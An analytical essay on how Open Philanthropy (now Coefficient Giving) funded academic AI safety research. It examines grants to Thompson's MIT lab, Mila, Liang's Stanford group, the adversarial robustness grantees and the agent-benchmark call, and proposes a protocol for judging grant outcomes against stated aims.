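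A reader pointed out in the comments on the post that neither paper acknowledged Open Philanthropy. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the more cited of the two, credits an MIT initiative and the Korean government. It appeared in July 2020, four months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to Thompson, so its flaws are not evidence of what the grants produced.

Peter Slattery, who worked at the lab, also objected to the timing. Grants like these pay for several years of work, and much of it might not have started or appeared yet. The largest grant ran for four years from March 2022 and was meant for hiring staff and expanding the lab, according to Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. It was a little over halfway through when defun wrote.

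defun replied that a lab's old papers still correlate with its new ones. This is a fair point about whether Open Philanthropy should have made the grants, since a funder has little else to go on beforehand. It is much weaker as evidence about the results.

Slattery also argued that these weren't "AI Safety" grants, because they were meant to model the trends and impacts of AI. But Open Philanthropy placed them in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, so defun was entitled to ask how they would reduce those risks. Whom the research would help is a more useful question than whether the word "safety" applies. One commenter thought Thompson's work on the cost of automation could help policymakers and journalists understand the economic effects of AI, but doubted that expert forecasters would learn much from it.

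Several commenters shared defun's doubts about the size of the later grants, which also surprised one of the lab's admirers. Some of the praise, like the criticism, relied on work that nobody had linked to the grants. A supporter listed *Algorithmic progress in language models* among Thompson's best work for reducing catastrophic risk, and defun answered that it came from Epoch, a separate research organisation, with Thompson as a guest author. Others defended his role in the paper, but nobody established that the MIT grants had paid for it.

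Better evidence has appeared since. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from Thompson's lab, does credit Open Philanthropy. It attributes most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with computing power, a finding that matters for predicting how fast AI will improve. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) and *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) study how scientists use AI models, and their connection to catastrophe is less clear. Both credit Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, but they give a grant number only for Sloan, so a reader can't tell which Open Philanthropy grant helped pay for them.

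### Comparing money and papers across the field

One way to try to avoid these problems is to compare total spending with total output. A 2026 forum post on the history of AI safety did this for each research area, using itemised grants and a keyword search of preprints. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants and the field's average number of papers per dollar.

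The papers in this comparison came from everyone working on interpretability, including company researchers, but the grants were only those that the post's author had found and could assign to a research area. The figure therefore doesn't mean that interpretability grants were 37 times as productive. For example, Todd and colleagues' interpretability paper credits Open Philanthropy, but if the money came from a grant that the post's author had recorded under a broader heading, the comparison would include the paper without its funding.

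The result is also fragile. If the author had missed another $9 million in interpretability grants, the factor would fall from 37 to about 4. The money is hard to count even for a single funder. Open Philanthropy's individual AI safety grants in the post's data add up to about $177 million, while the annual totals add up to about $305 million. The author explained that the two totals measure different things and warned that the keyword counts were only a rough guide to research activity.

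## What Open Philanthropy has published about its academic grants

Once an outsider knows which papers a grant paid for, Open Philanthropy's opinion of the work would be useful, because it knew what it hoped to get from each lab, could talk to the professors during the work, and had to decide whether to pay for more. It published a lot about its hopes for a few grants in 2017, much less about later grants, and very little about results.

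### The grants database

The main public record is a database of each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, most grants from 2012 to mid-2025 also had a page with a brief summary of the grantee's work. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now keeps its own database, and the old summaries are still online.

The summaries vary widely in length, even for grants to the same institute. Yoshua Bengio's group belongs to Mila, formerly called the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains in about a thousand words why the funder chose Bengio, how it settled on the amount, what its advisers doubted, and what would make it stop paying. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Mila another $2 million and described the grant in two sentences. They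 state the amount and the two-year term, say that the money supports Mila's research on AI safety, and place the grant in the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The page doesn't name a professor or project, although the 2024 grant was larger per year, at $1 million compared with $600,000 for the earlier one.

Open Philanthropy also wrote short entries for grants outside universities, such as the two-sentence description of its 2022 grant of $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

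The database also has gaps. Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, but leaves some out for safety or privacy reasons and combines others into a single entry. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*. Some academics receive Open Philanthropy money through other organisations. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its grants went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley to study how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any person. An outsider has to know to check FAR.AI's website to find such grants.

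Even the long pages are not independent assessments. Open Philanthropy's communications staff drafted them, the employee who had investigated the grant approved the text, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. Mila's staff reviewed the 2017 page before publication. A page written this way at the start of a grant is good evidence of the funder's intentions, but it provides no evidence about the grant's results.

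### The 2017 grant to Mila

The 2017 grant was for $2.4 million over four years. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal got $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University got $800,000.

Bengio had proposed several research directions but didn't have to keep to them. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with other safety researchers. Its technical advisers thought parts of his plan were quite likely to be valuable and had reservations about other parts, which the page does not identify. Open Philanthropy wasn't especially concerned, because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree about what was promising. It thought the grant would be worthwhile even if Bengio followed his proposal exactly.

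These terms make it hard to say later that the lab broke its promise, because Open Philanthropy approved in advance both following the plan and departing from it.

Open Philanthropy set stricter conditions for renewing Bengio's grant, a decision it planned to make in 2020. Renewal was likely if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if Open Philanthropy better understood how the research would be valuable. Renewal was unlikely if Bengio was spending half or more of the money on directions Open Philanthropy did not find particularly promising.

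Funders rarely publish a threshold like this, and it gives outsiders something definite to check. But it covers only the topics a lab works on, so a lab could meet it by working on the right questions and finding nothing. It also depends on Open Philanthropy's opinion of each research direction, which the funder expected to develop as it talked to Bengio. Papers don't show how much money went into each direction, so an outsider would need the lab's accounts to apply the threshold. The threshold applies only to Bengio, so a third of the money has no published standard.

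Open Philanthropy expected to talk to Bengio after six months and then once a year, and to publish notes "if the conversation warrants it". It also planned to spend several days in Montreal meeting his co-investigators. Web searches turn up no notes from these conversations and no later assessment of the grant. A reader in a forum discussion wondered whether anything useful had come out of the grant, but no one answered.

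We can infer little about the research from the lack of notes, because Open Philanthropy had promised them only if a conversation seemed worth writing up. Eight months after this grant began, it also changed its policy on following up on grants.

### The later grants to Mila

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Mila $237,931 to study AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether an AI system's interests matter morally. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal* records a companion grant of $210,552 to the university for the same project. The project was a new subject rather than a renewal of the safety research, but Open Philanthropy filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Any estimate of spending on catastrophic risk that adds up the grants in that focus area will therefore include this study of AI consciousness.

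Open Philanthropy's listing under the institute's old name shows only the 2017 and 2021 grants. This doesn't establish that the safety research disappointed the funder in 2020, or that the funder had changed its mind when it gave $2 million in 2024. Bengio may not have asked for a renewal, or may have had enough money from elsewhere, since Open Philanthropy thought in 2017 that Mila could use only a limited amount more.

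By 2024 Bengio's priorities had also changed. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an account of the funder's strategy by two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, includes him among the prominent researchers who have "pivoted their work toward AI safety". The 2024 grant may have been a response to that change, unrelated to the papers from the first grant.

Renewal of a grant is weak evidence that it succeeded. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) gives examples of policy groups whose grants Open Philanthropy renewed even though its check-ins had produced no major news, good or bad. Open Philanthropy did not expect most such groups to show clear results within a single grant.

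### Why there is so little follow-up in public

Open Philanthropy used to publish an in-depth write-up of most grants. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, announced the end of that practice in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy, and they still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. General readers seldom sent useful criticism of such posts, so he relied on people who knew the field. He also worried that the public would misread work on AI as alarmist or hostile to technology.

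Karnofsky still planned detailed write-ups of grants that were especially representative or interesting. The long page on Mila appeared ten months later, so Open Philanthropy had chosen to write it. It also chose to write its 2017 pages on Liang's grant at Stanford and on Levine and Dragan's at Berkeley. These are the best-documented academic grants, but they may not be typical.

A change in March 2018 matters more for judging results. Open Philanthropy had at first assumed it would publish a thorough review of how each grant turned out. Davis announced that it no longer planned to, because its giving was "hits-based", meaning it accepted many failures for the sake of a few large successes. If a grant had a 50% chance of working and failed, that is not necessarily a reason to give differently next time.

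Staff would instead hold informal phone calls with grantees about every six months and record three kinds of information internally. An "update" is news that raises or lowers expectations for the grant. A "lesson" changes how the staff member thinks about giving. "Impact" means a major milestone that has made the world better or worse. Davis gives the release of a paper as an example of something that is only an update, and says that Open Philanthropy would prioritize publishing unusually clear lessons and impact. University labs mostly produce papers, so under these rules Open Philanthropy will rarely make it a priority to write about their work.

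The policy didn't stop Open Philanthropy from reporting poor results. In the same post, Davis reported that a programme to bring Haitian farmers to the United States for seasonal work had helped 58 people against a goal of 150, and that Open Philanthropy had not renewed the grant. But that programme had a numerical target, which a lab free to choose its own projects doesn't have.

The current rules are similar. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* doesn't require formal reports from grantees by default, although some grants have stricter terms, as those from the 2022 alignment call did. When a grant comes up for renewal, staff investigate it again with more attention to what the grantee has done. Coefficient Giving must therefore hold many private judgements of academic labs.

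Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant can attach numerical predictions to it, such as an 80% chance that they will want to renew it, or a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 of these predictions across all of Open Philanthropy's causes. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 as true or false. Those 743 had an average Brier score of 0.217, where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

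Predictions about what an expert will think of a lab's work are close to what an outsider wants to know, but Prieto published only combined results, which measure how well staff forecast rather than how well grantees did. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it. The unscored predictions were not a random sample, because staff tended to wait until renewal to score predictions about active grants.

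### An outside analysis of the 2024 grants

Open Philanthropy has published so little about results that outsiders have mostly analysed what it chose to fund. In October 2024 a forum user spent a few hours sorting the technical AI safety grants in the database by subject. Grants for the year so far came to $28 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through the call for tests of AI agents. Excluding evaluations, funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The user concluded that very few grants went directly towards making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe.

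The user classified most grants by title alone and warned that there would be mistakes. Titles are a reasonable guide to subject, but knowing a grant's subject does little to establish its relevance to catastrophic risk, as the robustness and fairness papers discussed earlier show. The user also sorted grants by topic rather than by type of recipient, so the analysis has no separate figure for universities.

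An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. But the shortfall was large, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety giving in 2024 at $46 million.

If the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, the analysis missed $18 million, which makes its percentages much less certain. Evaluations received about $19 million of the original $28 million. Their share for the whole year could have been anywhere from about 40% to 80%, depending on where the other $18 million went. By the user's figures, funding for work other than evaluations fell about 80%, from about $45 million in 2022 to $9 million in 2024. If all of the missing money went to such work, the fall was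 about 40%.

The grantmaker also disagreed with the forum user about what evaluations are for. The user feared that people would learn from them exactly how and when dangerous systems emerge, but that nobody would act on the information. The grantmaker thought test results could persuade people to put more effort into safeguards, even expensive ones, by showing what models can do and how fast they are improving. Berger and Oehlsen add that companies can't fully predict what a new model will be capable of. Without good tests, millions of people might be using a model before the company discovers that it can help design a biological weapon.

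Both sides accept that a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. Berger and Oehlsen say that safeguards are needed to deal with the dangers evaluations identify. The grantmaker's reply describes how evaluations could lead to action but gives no case where one did. For an academic benchmark, the useful evidence would be a case where a company or government changed a decision because of a score.

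### Open Philanthropy's views on academic research

Open Philanthropy's general statements about its early grants are positive. Berger and Oehlsen say that it was deeply uncertain at first about what would help, so it supported academic research, new institutions and training for newcomers to the field. It gave grantees a lot of flexibility and knowingly funded people who disagreed with each other about the risks. The Coefficient Giving letter says that the researchers and organisations it supported have since done "field-defining work" in alignment, control and governance.

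The results Open Philanthropy reports in detail come from training programmes. The letter's main example from AI safety is MATS, a research mentorship programme that began as a side project and first received $250,000 in 2019. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* also praises mentorship programmes for producing some of the field's best technical talent. The 2017 academic grants also aimed to bring talented people into safety, and a similar figure for the students they funded would be fairly easy to produce.

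In a forum discussion from early 2023, one commenter was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded several academics who seemed obvious choices, and blamed a bias against academia. The employee who had recently taken over much of the technical safety grantmaking replied that the commenter had sent a list of these academics in late 2022, when the employee was working full-time on applications from organisations that had lost funding in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The employee added that nobody had decided to reject the academics, and regretted not contacting some of them sooner.

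But the employee also acknowledged disagreeing with the commenter about how well academic culture tracks the truth and how much academic research had contributed to AI alignment so far. These disagreements had probably made contacting the academics a lower priority. The employee presumably had the lower opinion of academic research, but didn't say so outright. The comment is one person's view of a whole sector, and the employee didn't name any lab that had disappointed anyone. The employee also expected to agree with many of the commenter's recommendations after looking into them.

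Lack of staff seems to have mattered at least as much as opinions. In another forum comment, Peter Favaloro, who also makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding over the previous year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent projects ready for funding.

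Searches turned up no retrospective by the funder on its academic safety grants as a group. One may exist in internal files or in a broader document, such as the separate update Coefficient Giving has published on its AI programme.

### Reasons not to publish verdicts

A funder can have good reasons for keeping its assessments private. Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* mentions that clear writing takes staff time and that grantees may be uncomfortable with what the funder wants to say. A harsh review of a small lab would also reflect on two or three doctoral students who are about to look for jobs. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, which reviews its contribution to another organisation's grant round, mostly leaves projects unnamed to avoid unwarranted damage of this kind. Professors might also be less frank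 about failed experiments if they expected to read about them on the funder's website. And the funder may be wrong, as Dewey at first was about part of Liang's research.

People have argued on forums about whether these reasons justify such short entries. One participant predicted that readers would pick at every analysis Open Philanthropy released, and doubted that the mistakes they found would be worth the time spent responding. Others replied that Open Philanthropy could publish something between one paragraph and a full internal analysis, such as parts of the original application, which would take almost no extra work. They also pointed to GiveWell, which has revised its estimates many times after public criticism and still has a good reputation. Karnofsky had already explained that he thought the two organisations differed because GiveWell exists to advise the public, so people need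 to see its reasoning before they follow its recommendations.

Excerpts from applications would help readers compare a lab's plans with its papers, but they wouldn't show how the funder rated the results. The most important argument for keeping those ratings private comes from hits-based giving, but it justifies less secrecy than it seems to. It is a good reason to look at many grants together instead of judging a lab by one, because that is the only way to find out whether the hits are arriving. If each grant has a 10% chance of a major success, ten grants will produce no major successes about 35% of the time, which is too often to support any conclusion. Forty grants will produce none only about 1.5% of the time.

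Reviewing many grants need not take much staff time. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. If a careful review takes 40 hours, reviewing all of them would take four people a year, but a random sample of 40 would take one person less than ten months. The funder could then publish how many grants produced relevant research, ordinary research, or little of anything, without naming any lab. It has already done something similar with its staff's predictions.

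## Comparing the stated purpose of a grant with the papers that followed

Open Philanthropy rarely published its opinion of a lab's output, but it stated the purpose of nearly every grant. An outsider can compare that stated purpose with the papers that credit the grant. They have to decide what the statement means before reading the papers, because a determined reader could later interpret it to fit almost any paper.

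### A protocol for the comparison

1. Copy the aim and dates from the grant page, in the funder's words at the time of the award, and write down what a failure would look like.
2. List the papers that credit the grant. If a paper credits only the funder, list it separately, since the money may have come from another grant.
3. Remove names, dates and acknowledgements, and mix these papers with others from the same lab, including papers from the three years before the award.
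4. Show one group of experts the aims of several unrelated grants, and ask which aim, if any, each paper serves.
5. Ask a second group how relevant each paper is to catastrophic risk, without showing them any aims.
6. Restore the names and dates, and compare the papers that credit the grant with the lab's earlier ones.

An expert shown one aim and one paper will usually find some connection between them, so the first group has to choose among several. The second group is separate because someone who has just decided that a paper does what the funder asked may be inclined to call it relevant too. Specialists will still recognise some well-known papers, and should say when they do.

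The two ratings give four possible results for each paper:

| | Relevant to catastrophic risk | Of little relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the aim | The grant worked as planned | The lab did what the funder asked, but the aim was doubtful |
| Does not serve the aim | The lab left the aim for something useful | The lab missed the aim and produced ordinary research |

Irrelevant papers can result from the funder's mistake as well as the lab's failure, though critics often blame only the lab. A lab that promised tests for deceptive models but published on image compression did not do what it proposed. If a lab promised defences for image classifiers and published good ones, it did the work it was funded to do, and the funder made the mistake if those defences do nothing about catastrophic risk.

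Many grants will have too few credited papers for a percentage to be informative. If three papers credit a grant and two are relevant, the success rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. It is better to describe the three papers and leave out the rate.

### Why no lab can fail a vague aim

Suppose a funder gives a machine-learning lab money for "research on machine learning". Any paper the lab publishes would fit that purpose, so no list of papers could show that the lab fell short. Real grants have narrower purposes, but the same problem arises whenever the lab's ordinary output already fits the stated purpose.

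Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, gives an idea of how bad the problem is. Let *a* be the chance that a paper serves the aim if the grant redirected the lab's research, and *b* the chance if the lab carried on as before. After one paper that serves the aim,

new odds = old odds × a / b

Suppose eight in ten of a lab's earlier papers were about robustness, and a grant for robustness research would raise this to nine in ten if it redirected the lab. An evaluator who initially thought it 50% likely that the grant redirected the lab should move only to 53% after seeing one robustness paper. Now suppose the grant was for a cybersecurity benchmark, which the lab had an 80% chance of producing if the grant redirected it and a 10% chance otherwise. After seeing the benchmark, the same evaluator should move to 89%. These numbers are invented, but an outsider can use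 the lab's earlier papers to estimate how likely it was to produce such work without being redirected.

An aim can also be impossible to show as failed because its result lies too far in the future. "To make advanced AI safer" excludes plenty of research, but when a three-year grant ends, nobody can check whether the aim was met.

### The 2021 robustness grants

Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants for adversarial robustness have both problems. The largest went to Aleksander Madry of MIT, whose 2017 paper on adversarial training Hendrycks and Mazeika used as their example of how robustness could lead to lower risk. Nine others are on record, including one to Shibani Santurkar listed in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*.

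| Researcher | University | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
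| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

The ten grants total about $4.45 million, nearly a third of which went to Madry. Each ran for three years except Raghunathan's, which paid for postdoctoral research. Nine have the same stated purpose, research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". The stated purpose of Jia's also includes out-of-distribution generalisation, the ability to cope with data unlike the training data.

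This phrase could mean that the researchers should study adversarial robustness, which Open Philanthropy had its own reasons for thinking useful, in which case any competent robustness paper meets the aim. Or it could mean that the research should actually make AI safer, but the descriptions don't say which systems it should protect, or from what. An evaluator who follows the protocol can't complete the first step, because there is no way to specify what would count as failure.

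If the aim was only to study the subject, research on image classifiers fulfilled it. Madry and Kolter were known for such research, and Open Philanthropy presumably chose them for that reason. Its relevance to safety is much less certain, because someone still has to show that defences against small changes to an image would help with a system that exploits flaws in its objective. Until then, more such papers would mostly serve an aim of doubtful relevance. That would be a criticism of Open Philanthropy's reasoning, and the professors would have done nothing dishonest.

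A success rate can't be calculated yet because the grant descriptions don't list any resulting papers. Someone would first have to compile the papers that credit the ten grants. The robustness paper by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues credits a gift from Open Philanthropy, but it appeared in 2020, before these awards.

When the papers match a grant's stated purpose, comparing them with earlier papers will be more informative for some grants than for others. Madry, Kolter, Hein and Wagner were already professors, and at least Madry and Kolter had published on the same subject for years, so another robustness paper from either group would be weak evidence that the money changed anything. But Open Philanthropy described five of the grants as support for early-career research, and Raghunathan was a postdoctoral researcher. These six grants made up about 46% of the money. A researcher who is just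 starting a lab has fewer projects to continue, so it should be easier to see what the grant added.

#### Whether later research on language models changes the verdict

Several of these researchers later worked on language models. Tsipras co-wrote the HELM paper, which describes a Stanford test of language models and appeared in a journal in 2023, when his robustness grant should still have been running. Madry co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 announcement of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of a coding benchmark from Princeton.

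Neither example is evidence that the robustness grants eventually succeeded. Both projects mainly measure what models can do or how they behave on a broad range of tests, and neither continues the research on defending image classifiers. HELM also had its own grant from Open Philanthropy, so an evaluator who credited it to Tsipras's robustness grant as well would count it twice.

A better case would be a paper on jailbreaks that one of these labs published during the grant and that acknowledged its funding. The paper would plainly be about adversarial robustness, and it would concern systems much closer to the ones people worry about. If its method grew out of the lab's research on images, the image papers would deserve some of the credit too, and this is the kind of transfer Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped for. If the lab changed subject only because the whole field did, the image papers would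 be no more relevant than before.

Even then, the funder might not rate the work highly today. In later guidance for one research area, Coefficient Giving prefers work on "safety", meaning violations that arise when nobody is trying to make a model misbehave, to work on "security", meaning whether an attacker can cause a violation. Most adversarial robustness research is about attackers. But the funder hasn't abandoned the subject, since four of the eight favourite areas in the 2025 call were in adversarial machine learning. It would also be unfair to judge a 2021 grant by a preference the funder wrote down later.

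Open Philanthropy gave two of the ten researchers more money. According to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, Xie's second grant came in January 2023, two years into the first. Open Philanthropy later supported Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon. Neither grant description repeats the phrase about improving AI safety. This omission is weak evidence, but the shorter descriptions at least make clear that the funder asked only for robustness research.

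### Percy Liang's grants at Stanford

Liang's group at Stanford is a useful comparison because Open Philanthropy paid it several times, with aims that became easier to check.

| Grant | Stated aim | How the lab could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, $1,337,600 | Technical progress, a pipeline of younger researchers, and a better-established field | Hardly at all on topic, since the research directions were open |
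| 2021, $1,500,000 | Faster technical progress and a pipeline of younger researchers | By training nobody who goes on to work on alignment |
| HELM, $250,000 | An extra engineer | By not hiring one |
| Cybersecurity benchmark, $2,937,000 | A benchmark of what AI agents can do in cybersecurity | By not producing one |

The HELM aim is easy to check, but an outsider learns little from it. It describes what the grant pays for, so the lab could meet it in full even if nobody ever used HELM.

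#### The 2017 plan

Before making the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy paid $25,000 so that Liang could spend time on the application, and asked for a written account of the problems, why they mattered and how to make progress on them. Two technical advisers reviewed the account and both recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts.

Liang planned to begin with some of these topics:

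- robustness against adversarial attacks
- verifying that a machine-learning system is implemented correctly
- getting a model to know what it doesn't know
- using English or a similar language, in dialogue, to tell a system what its goals are

The last has the clearest connection to loss of control, because it is about conveying to a system what people want when it might otherwise pursue something else. Liang also expected the research to clarify how existing work on reliable machine learning relates to the risks from advanced AI. An outsider could check whether it did by looking for a paper in which the group explains the relationship.

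The follow-up questions are much less demanding. Open Philanthropy wanted to ask how the research was going, whether the team had formed new perspectives or changed its priorities, and whether the funder could help in other ways. No answer to any of these would count as a failure. They are still sensible questions between people who trust each other, and Open Philanthropy was "highly confident" that Liang shared its interests and values. Open Philanthropy also planned in-depth conversations every six months and informal ones about once a month, so its staff probably learned a good deal that the questions don't reflect.

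Open Philanthropy's criteria for renewing the grant are more useful. It said it would consider its advisers' evaluation of the work, Liang's next steps, and how well the programme had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that alignment research turned out to be a poor fit for Liang or his students.

#### The papers

The fairness paper by Khani, Raghunathan and Liang credits Open Philanthropy and appeared in 2019, in the middle of the first grant. The money probably came from that grant, though Open Philanthropy also gave fellowships to individual students. The paper is not about any of the four topics. It comes closest to robustness because it gives a guarantee about shifting populations, but it does not consider attacks on the model. It also does not explain how reliable machine learning relates to advanced AI. It therefore fits the plan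 poorly, and its connection to catastrophic risk is also weak.

A sceptic of academic grants would expect this. But we can't estimate a rate from one paper by a group with about three funded students over four years. Liang also hadn't broken any promise, because the topics were only a starting point. The group's other paper mentioned earlier, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, would match the grant's stated purpose much better, because it is about certified defences, which is close to the first topic. But it appeared in January 2018, only six months after the grant began, so the project may well have started before the grant.

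A paper can include a grantee among its authors and acknowledge the funder without being a product of that grantee's funding. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the 2026 paper on predicting benchmark scores, lists its funding author by author. The Open Philanthropy gift went to Tatsunori Hashimoto, while Liang's support came from DARPA. Counting every Liang paper that mentions Open Philanthropy would wrongly attribute this one to his grants.

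The grant may have done better at its aim of bringing in younger researchers. Raghunathan co-wrote the fairness paper and the certified defences paper, and Open Philanthropy later funded her as a postdoctoral researcher and again as a professor. If the Stanford grant paid for part of her training, her later career counts in its favour. This evidence is slightly circular, because Open Philanthropy both set the aim and chose to fund her later work.

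Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year, up from about $334,000. The increase suggests that it was satisfied, and because it had published its test in advance, this renewal is somewhat stronger evidence of that than most. But the three-sentence announcement mentions the 2017 grant only in passing and doesn't assess its results. The advisers may have admired the papers, or found them ordinary but thought the students excellent.

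#### The cybersecurity benchmark

Open Philanthropy paid for the cybersecurity benchmark through its 2023 call for tests of AI agents. The resulting benchmark, Cybench, consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The hardest tasks take people days. Liang's group delivered what the grant described, and an outsider can see this without any theory of alignment.

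Cybench's relevance is also easier to defend. In its February 2025 call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, Coefficient Giving counts it among the benchmarks that government institutes used to test new models before release. But the funder notes that Cybench measures a precursor to the hacking ability that could cause a catastrophe, and does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable kind of previously unknown flaw.

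A close fit between a grant's stated aim and the resulting work is less impressive if the grantee had a say in the aim. When Open Philanthropy published the 2023 call, it thanked Liang, among others, for comments on a draft. Stanford then received nearly 12% of the $25 million awarded. Open Philanthropy did disclose the help, and in a field with few experts, the people best able to improve a call are often also the strongest applicants.

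### The dispute over the agent benchmarks

Two other grants from the same call drew a public complaint. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan to benchmark how well AI agents do software engineering. It gave Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig to build a benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

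A forum critic objected that both professors build agents. Narasimhan's public profile listed developing autonomous systems as a goal. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, an agent that writes software on its own. The critic feared that money meant for measuring dangerous abilities would help create them.

#### The funder's answer

Open Philanthropy had anticipated this problem and excluded proposals to design better agents from its call. One example it gave of such work was *Reflexion*, a 2023 paper that Narasimhan co-wrote on getting agents to learn from their mistakes by reflecting on them in words.

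Open Philanthropy repeated the rule at a webinar in November 2023. The slides, *Two new RFPs [requests for proposals] on the real-world impacts of LLMs [large language models]*, listed "projects to construct more capable LLM agents or tools" as out of scope. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy explained that grantees would need to put some effort into a capable agent, because a weak one would make existing models look less able than they are, but he expected them to spend most of their effort on the measurement.

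In the slides, the presenter also repeats the personal view that the benefits of most such benchmarks outweigh the risk of speeding up AI, and adds that a grantee could keep some of them private.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, had tested this view before launching the call by surveying 47 fairly senior people working on existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the call, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. However, 11 of the 30 described their first reaction as torn. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the call would help. He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do when a test revealed dangerous abilities. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, said it depended on how much research on the most capable agents the money would pay for.

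Habryka's condition is close to the critic's complaint. The survey couldn't settle it, because Cotra asked about the call before anyone had chosen the grantees. She also asked people to ignore opportunity cost, so a respondent could approve of the call and still think the money would do more good elsewhere.

#### The replies to the critic

In the most thorough reply on the forum, the commenter accepted part of the complaint. The commenter argued that a funder can reasonably pay someone for useful work even if that person also does harmful work, but acknowledged that the money might subsidise the harmful work and that a researcher with poor judgement about what to build might also make a poor benchmark. The commenter thought these risks were greatest when a funder can't tell whether it got what it paid for, and considered benchmarks unusually easy to check.

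The commenter also rejected "advancing capabilities" as a category, because some capabilities research may be very good for the world and some very bad. A new benchmark could give developers a target, but they already had others, whereas people trying to understand AI had few good tests. Even so, the commenter was mildly sceptical of the grants and expected most projects of this kind to have underwhelming results.

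The critic then asked about the amounts, noting that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. The commenter thought the grants looked high but fairly normal for universities. Another participant defended them as a way to attract academics to AI safety. On that view, roughly $1.5 million would probably be too much if it led to one more person working on safety a year later, but almost certainly worthwhile if it led to ten. This may be true, but neither grant description mentions recruitment, and an evaluator can justify almost any grant by adding a new aim after the award.

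#### What Carnegie Mellon delivered

In the clearest of these cases, the Carnegie Mellon lab delivered what its grant described within about nine months. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* dates the grant to March 2024, and TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company by Xu and colleagues, followed in December. Its tasks include software engineering, project management and finance. The paper's acknowledgements name Open Philanthropy as the only funder, its subtitle is nearly the same as the title of the call for proposals, and Neubig is the last author.

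It did less well on the three priorities Open Philanthropy set for benchmarks in its call. The tasks should measure what they are meant to measure, the hardest should be consequential, and scores should rise gradually as agents improve.

Xu and colleagues chose types of job using a US government database of occupations, which is better than inventing tasks from a computer scientist's daily life. But they wrote many of the tasks from their own experience and warned that these might differ from what people do in real companies.

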